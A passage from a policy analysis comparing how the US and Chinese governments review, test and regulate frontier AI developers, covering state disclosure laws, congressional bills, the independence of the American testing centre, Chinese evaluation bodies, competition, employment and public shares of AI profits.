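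A government that wants to review a model without causing a growing delay should therefore let the developer's staff keep using it under close monitoring. An unreleased model can still do damage from inside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so officials could limit the riskiest uses, such as unsupervised work with internet access, while still allowing ordinary programming.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

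States have written the main public rules for frontier developers. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires developers to get approval before a release.

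The Trump administration wants a single national AI policy. On 11 December 2025 the president signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The order set up a group in the Justice Department to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the order's aim as overriding such laws or penalising the states that pass them, and expects states to challenge any concrete step. Because an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, the president also told White House advisers to seek legislation from Congress (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

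The proposals the White House sent in March 2026 would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Around the time of the June order, members of both parties circulated a draft that would set up a federal system and temporarily suspend certain state laws, the law firm Pillsbury reports.

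Companies reasonably object to conflicting state rules, because a developer cannot sensibly train a different model for each state. The objection is weaker for the disclosure laws. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline too, although the two states may define an incident differently. If Congress overrode these laws and left only the secret federal framework, the public would lose its legal right to read developers' safety plans and get nothing comparable in return.

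### The bills before Congress

Several bills would replace the current ad hoc approach with a statute. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsors, would make a civilian-led federal system responsible for frontier AI. The Center for American Progress describes this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the problem. It wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, with safeguards against abuse.

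Anthropic has also asked for a law. In its June statement, it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical facts. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would let evaluators work without a licence and override some state laws. The company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

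| | Who can hold back a model | On what ground | What check exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export letter | The commerce secretary | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | None beforehand, and an uncertain lawsuit afterwards |
| Voluntary framework | Nobody, on paper | None stated in the order | None, since the order creates no rights a company can enforce |
| Center for American Progress' proposal | The executive branch, temporarily | For Congress to define | Disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress |
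| Anthropic's leaked draft | The government, through a court | Imminent catastrophic risk | The court decides first |

Under Anthropic's draft, Lutnick would have had to convince a judge on 12 June that Fable threatened an imminent catastrophe. He would probably have failed, because older models could write the same exploit, so the draft would have blocked the action that hurt Anthropic most. It might also block useful actions. A model that made ordinary ransomware much cheaper could do enormous damage without any single attack being catastrophic, and a danger that builds over months may not look imminent until it is too late to contain.

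A better rule might let officials pause a release at once for a short fixed period, perhaps 14 days, and require them to give the developer written reasons. To extend the pause, they would have to convince a judge who is allowed to see classified evidence that the model adds a serious danger beyond what people can already do with other models. The requirement to show added danger would have helped Anthropic in June, but it would not protect a developer whose model really was the first of its kind. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, could pass such a law but would need Republican votes to override a veto.

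## Checking that the public interest is served

A state-backed AI company can do very well while the public gains little. To find out whether the public gained, an assessor has to look separately at safety, fair competition, privacy, free expression, jobs and the public's share of the profits. One policy can help with some of these and harm others. China's filing system, for example, lets users keep their conversations out of training data but limits what a chatbot may tell them about politics.

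The two governments define several of these goods differently. The American testing centre, CAISSI, concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page of NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre. In China, safety also covers political stability, so officials treat much of what Americans call free expression as a risk.

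China has had a national privacy law since November 2021. Jernite and colleagues note that it restricts automated decisions about people and unfair differences in treatment. The United States relies mostly on state laws and on federal laws for particular industries. But a privacy law may protect people better from companies than from the state, and Chinese police still collect huge amounts of surveillance video.

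### Backer and judge

A government that invests in a company, buys from it and promotes it abroad also has to judge whether its products are safe. An official who finds a serious flaw may lower the value of the government's shares, delay a system that another department has ordered or help a foreign competitor win a sale. These consequences can affect the official's decisions even if nobody is corrupt. If the tester and the promoter work for the same minister, and only the promoter has a target to meet, the minister will hear about the target more often than about safety.

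The US Commerce Department has nearly all of these roles. It holds the Intel shares, promotes AI exports and restricts them. It also has a National AI Center that connects AI companies with federal buyers (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). Within the department, CAISI tests companies' models, serves as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and represents the country abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. If its testers found that American models needed stricter rules, the finding would weaken their colleagues' case to foreign governments.

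*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, recommends that no organisation both provide services to a developer and later audit that developer. Congress applied a similar principle to nuclear power in 1974. It broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, and gave regulation to a new body.

The main argument against separating testing from promotion is that few people understand frontier models, and testers who work closely with companies learn about new abilities sooner. This is a good reason for testers and promoters to share information, but they can do so without reporting to the same boss.

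### Six tests for an assessor

An assessor can apply the same six tests to any government that both backs and judges AI companies. The verdicts here are about the review of models.

| Test | What to ask | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does a law give officials the power they use? | Weak | Mostly met |
| Published criteria | Can a company read what it has to pass? | Not met | Partly met |
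| Independent examiner | Could the examiner report a failure without risking a job or a budget? | Not met | Not met |
| Equal treatment | Do officials treat similar companies alike? | Doubtful | Impossible to tell |
| Right of appeal | Can a company overturn a bad decision in time? | Partly met | Weak |
| Measured results | Does anyone publish evidence that the public gained? | Mostly not met | Mostly not met |

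China has the stronger legal basis because its 2023 measures on generative AI are binding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) interprets Article 17 of those measures as requiring a security assessment before release. That reading would justify the CAC's insistence on consent before launch, but the filing procedure the CAC relies on lets companies file afterwards.

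The American centre has no comparable statute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to act on the centre's findings. (Transformer is a news site whose main funder also supports AI safety work.) In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

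A Chinese company can read the published pass marks for its own assessment, but not the details of the official test. An American developer faces a classified hacking test and a secret review framework.

### What happened to the American testing centre

The Biden administration created the centre as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within the standards institute, according to NIST (2025). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language.

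The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of their models. It has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns held the job for four days in April 2026. The White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the standards institute, has been acting director since.

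In June the administration told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials implemented the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Politicians from both parties objected. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help outside researchers (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August Democratic representative Ro Khanna asked Lutnick to explain the blocked reports and the changes of director (Khanna, 2026).

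On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials. Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise the centre's work, or that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

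The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move. A Commerce official said that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

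### How serious the loss of independence is

The centre released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the reported pause (NIST (2026)), so the Associated Press's report that it had stopped publishing its research is too broad. NIST also lists a later assessment of GLM-5.3, guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks.

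The public lacks reports on American models. The models named in the centre's recent assessments are Chinese. In 2024, under its original name, the centre worked with its British counterpart to publish pre-release tests of American models. Foreign buyers will reasonably give less weight to the work of a government laboratory that reports mainly on the flaws of its country's competitors. Khanna complains that even the reports on Chinese models no longer cover propaganda and censorship, which the centre was supposed to study under Trump's own AI Action Plan.

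The known evidence concerns whom the testers answer to and what they may publish, and includes no case of the White House changing a test result. The centre also already had little influence. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June withdrawal, but that its findings hardly affected the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

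The chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute also advises the prime minister on AI, yet the institute still publishes embarrassing results about models and its own tests. A tester's independence may therefore depend less on distance from the head of government than on permission to publish, a secure budget and a director whom politicians cannot easily remove. An informal reporting line threatens all three because it leaves no record of what the White House asked for.

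CAISI's budget is small and insecure. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. Transformer counts $15 million for 2026 by including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund, and puts the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in more revenue every three hours than the centre's annual appropriation. Obernolte's bill would allow the centre $20 million, compared with $100 million in an earlier draft law.

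Other agencies run the classified hacking tests. One of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

Private evaluators can fill part of the gap, but companies usually choose them, pay them or set the terms of their access, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories with access like an employee's. According to Anthropic's October update, the company cannot veto reports by METR, one such evaluator, but it can require narrow redactions. The arrangement gives evaluators more independence than most paid auditors have, but the companies could still end it.

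Another model is the draft law that would have authorised $100 million, under which the centre would license private auditors and every large developer would need one. But developers could still ignore their auditor's advice. The scheme would work better if developers paid into a common fund and the centre assigned the auditors, because auditors could then report serious flaws without risking the loss of a customer.

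### Who tests models in China

China has no single counterpart to CAISSI. The CAC and its provincial offices run the compulsory checks on public chatbots, sometimes with outside agencies. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* therefore recommends the CAC and its subordinate bodies as the best partners for American officials who want to discuss mandatory testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that Beijing has no evaluator with clear authority to test for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and that no single American institution is clearly responsible for this either.

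| Chinese body | What it does | Whom it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CAC and provincial offices | Compulsory checks of public services | The state, including its censors |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Voluntary safety assessments and certificates | The industry ministry |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety research and tests | Government money, and it builds models itself |
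| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | International contacts and a network of experts | Government support and its member institutions |

CAICT is the closest to a technical testing centre. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review by the American research institute IAPS, describes it as a think tank inside the industry ministry. In 2026 it invited companies to register for safety assessments, tested models in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). It developed its safety benchmark with an alliance of AI companies (ChinAI's *Abandoned?*).

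The tests still have some value despite these ties. In November 2025 CAICT reported that two of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family were high-risk. A body that only promoted the industry would have had little reason to announce that. But certification is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away. CAICT is also part of a ministry that wants the industry to grow.

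CnAISDA has prominent leaders, including the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Others come from CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory, so the association is hardly an independent check on those two organizations. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the association's resources as limited. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government supports CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and expects tension between the association's safety work and Beijing's wish for economic growth.

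A university group, the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, could become more independent. Dai Jiarun of Fudan University co-founded the lab, which is building systems for third-party testing. Fudan is a public university, so even if the lab is independent of AI companies, it may not be independent of the state.

### Equal treatment and appeals

Companies have reason to doubt that American officials treat them all alike. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's model to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. A start-up with the same concerns would probably not have reached a cabinet member. Burns's removal also suggests that a connection with Anthropic counted against a person, whatever his technical skill.

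In China, the lawyers who guided companies through filing described procedures that varied between companies. This could reflect favouritism, or different products and overworked officials. The CAC could settle much of the question by publishing approval times for companies with and without state shareholders.

American courts can act quickly. A judge blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. But the export controls on its models lasted only 18 days, so even a ruling that fast would have come when the dispute was nearly over. Chinese law also lets companies sue government agencies, but a developer that will soon need the CAC's consent for its next product has a strong reason not to. An appeal by a developer also doesn't help members of the public who think officials have approved an unsafe model.

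### Measuring results

Both governments mostly measure AI activity. China publishes the number of services that have filed, and its core AI industry reached 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). That exceeds the 2017 plan's 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan, assuming officials still define the industry the same way. The industry grew, but hospital patients and factory workers may not have benefited.

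In September 2026 Trump asked American developers for "tremendous self-policing" under their voluntary safety agreement, but the administration has not explained how it will check that they comply. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards. A comparable record for AI would show how many serious incidents each developer had, how quickly it fixed the flaws that testers reported and how often a model passed review and later caused harm.

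### Competition law

China has revised its two main competition laws, which cover monopolies and unfair competition. A company's market power can now rest on its data, algorithms, capital or platform rules. Jernite and colleagues interpret the revisions as an attempt to keep markets open to challengers while the digital industry grows. China has more large model developers and a less concentrated cloud market than the United States, but the laws may not be the cause, since local governments and state funds also supported many competing companies. The best-known penalty, Alibaba's fine, dates from 2021, before the legislature revised either law. A case against a state-owned cloud company would be a better test of whether Beijing applies the rules to its own businesses.

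In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. These partnerships are hard to police with merger law because a cloud company can gain influence over a developer through a minority stake and a long computing contract, without buying it. The report gave the public useful information but imposed no duties on anyone.

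In September 2025, a US federal judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini AI app. The ruling came in a case about Google's search monopoly that the government had brought in 2020. Competition law can therefore be applied to AI products, but this may happen years after a company has become dominant.

### Jobs

China's State Council issued employment guidelines for the AI era in October 2026. They contain 18 tasks in six areas: creating jobs with AI, introducing AI in ways that preserve employment, improving digital skills, providing better job services, protecting workers and their social security, and monitoring risks. The guidelines also call for a mechanism to assess how many jobs a use of AI may threaten, and more help for people who change occupation.

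China's general instructions to limit job losses from AI are too new to have results. A local official whose superiors ask every year about the AI Plus programme's adoption targets will probably pay less attention to these instructions. Officials would weigh the two aims more equally if they also had a target for how many displaced workers find comparable work within a year.

Xinhua reports that new AI-related job postings on one recruitment site rose by 789% in a year. The figure shows growing demand for AI specialists, but it doesn't include the number of postings at the start of the period or any jobs lost elsewhere. Workers who lose their jobs, such as translators, usually cannot become AI engineers within a month.

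The US government has no comparable set of tasks spanning all its agencies. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread disruption to the American labour market from AI as of July 2026. That is a reason not to rush into expensive programmes, but also a reason to collect data now, because researchers will later need a record of employment before any such disruption.

### Sharing the gains

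The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a public fund. The government would also get votes and board seats in those companies. A seven-member commission would oversee the fund, which would pay money directly to the public as its value grew. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

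At their 2026 valuations, half of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $909 billion. If the fund paid out 4% of that each year, 340 million Americans would receive about $107 each. The payments would rise if the companies grew or the law covered more companies, and fall if investors paid less for shares in the next companies after seeing the state take half of these.

The bill would also make the conflict between the government's roles as backer and judge much worse, since it would be the largest shareholder in the companies whose models it tests. Non-voting shares, or a tax on unusually high profits, would give the public a share of the gains with less political control. The Treasury would still earn more when AI companies did, so the testers would need protection from pressure by the Treasury.

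In China, state funds already own shares in AI companies, but ordinary citizens receive no direct payment from them. The October guidelines call for adapting income distribution to AI but do not commit the government to a particular method.

| Measure | Stage in December 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| China's revised competition laws | In force | No clear evidence of an effect on AI |
| US report on cloud partnerships | Published January 2025 | Public information, no new duties |
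| US search case against Google | Court order of September 2025 | A ban on exclusive deals for Gemini |
| China's employment guidelines | Issued October 2026 | None yet |
| A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | A bill in Congress | None |
| Bill to put CAISSI into law | Through a House committee | None |

### Who gains leverage from state backing

State backing can give the public some leverage. A company that wants chips, federal land or contracts has a reason to accept inspections that no law requires. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its models. Chinese developers that want to sell general chatbots to government offices must complete filing first.

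A government can also become dependent on the companies it backs. Chen argues that Washington is devoting so much public capacity to AI investment that it is propping up the technology, fossil-fuel, property and asset-management industries. Officials in that position may avoid any rule that could end the boom. The Congressional Research Service points to pressure that exists even without subsidies. Eight large companies with major AI business make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, the main American share index, and a sharp fall in their value would hurt many people's savings.

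So far, officials have usually had more power over a single company than over the whole industry. Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay another. But after technology executives reportedly objected to the planned executive order, its review period shrank from 90 days to 30. Chinese regulators stopped Ant's share listing and fined Alibaba, but the CAC dropped its strictest demands on chatbots after scholars and businesses protested. Industry influence did some good in that case, because no developer could have met the original demands.

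Officials can also use their leverage in ways that don't serve the public. For example, the Pentagon used its position as a buyer to attack a supplier's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, limits that many citizens may have wanted to keep. Earlier access for government testers is a clearer public benefit, provided the testers can publish their findings or make someone act on them.

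Enforcement records would help to decide between the two arguments. If officials found 50 similar violations at state-backed companies and 50 at other companies, but punished 10 of the first group and 20 of the second, state backing would seem to lead to leniency. If they punished both groups equally often, and the backed companies also accepted extra inspections, the public would seem to be getting something in return for its money. Neither government publishes records that would allow this comparison. They could start by publishing a list of every company they have backed, what it promised in return and whether it kept the promise.
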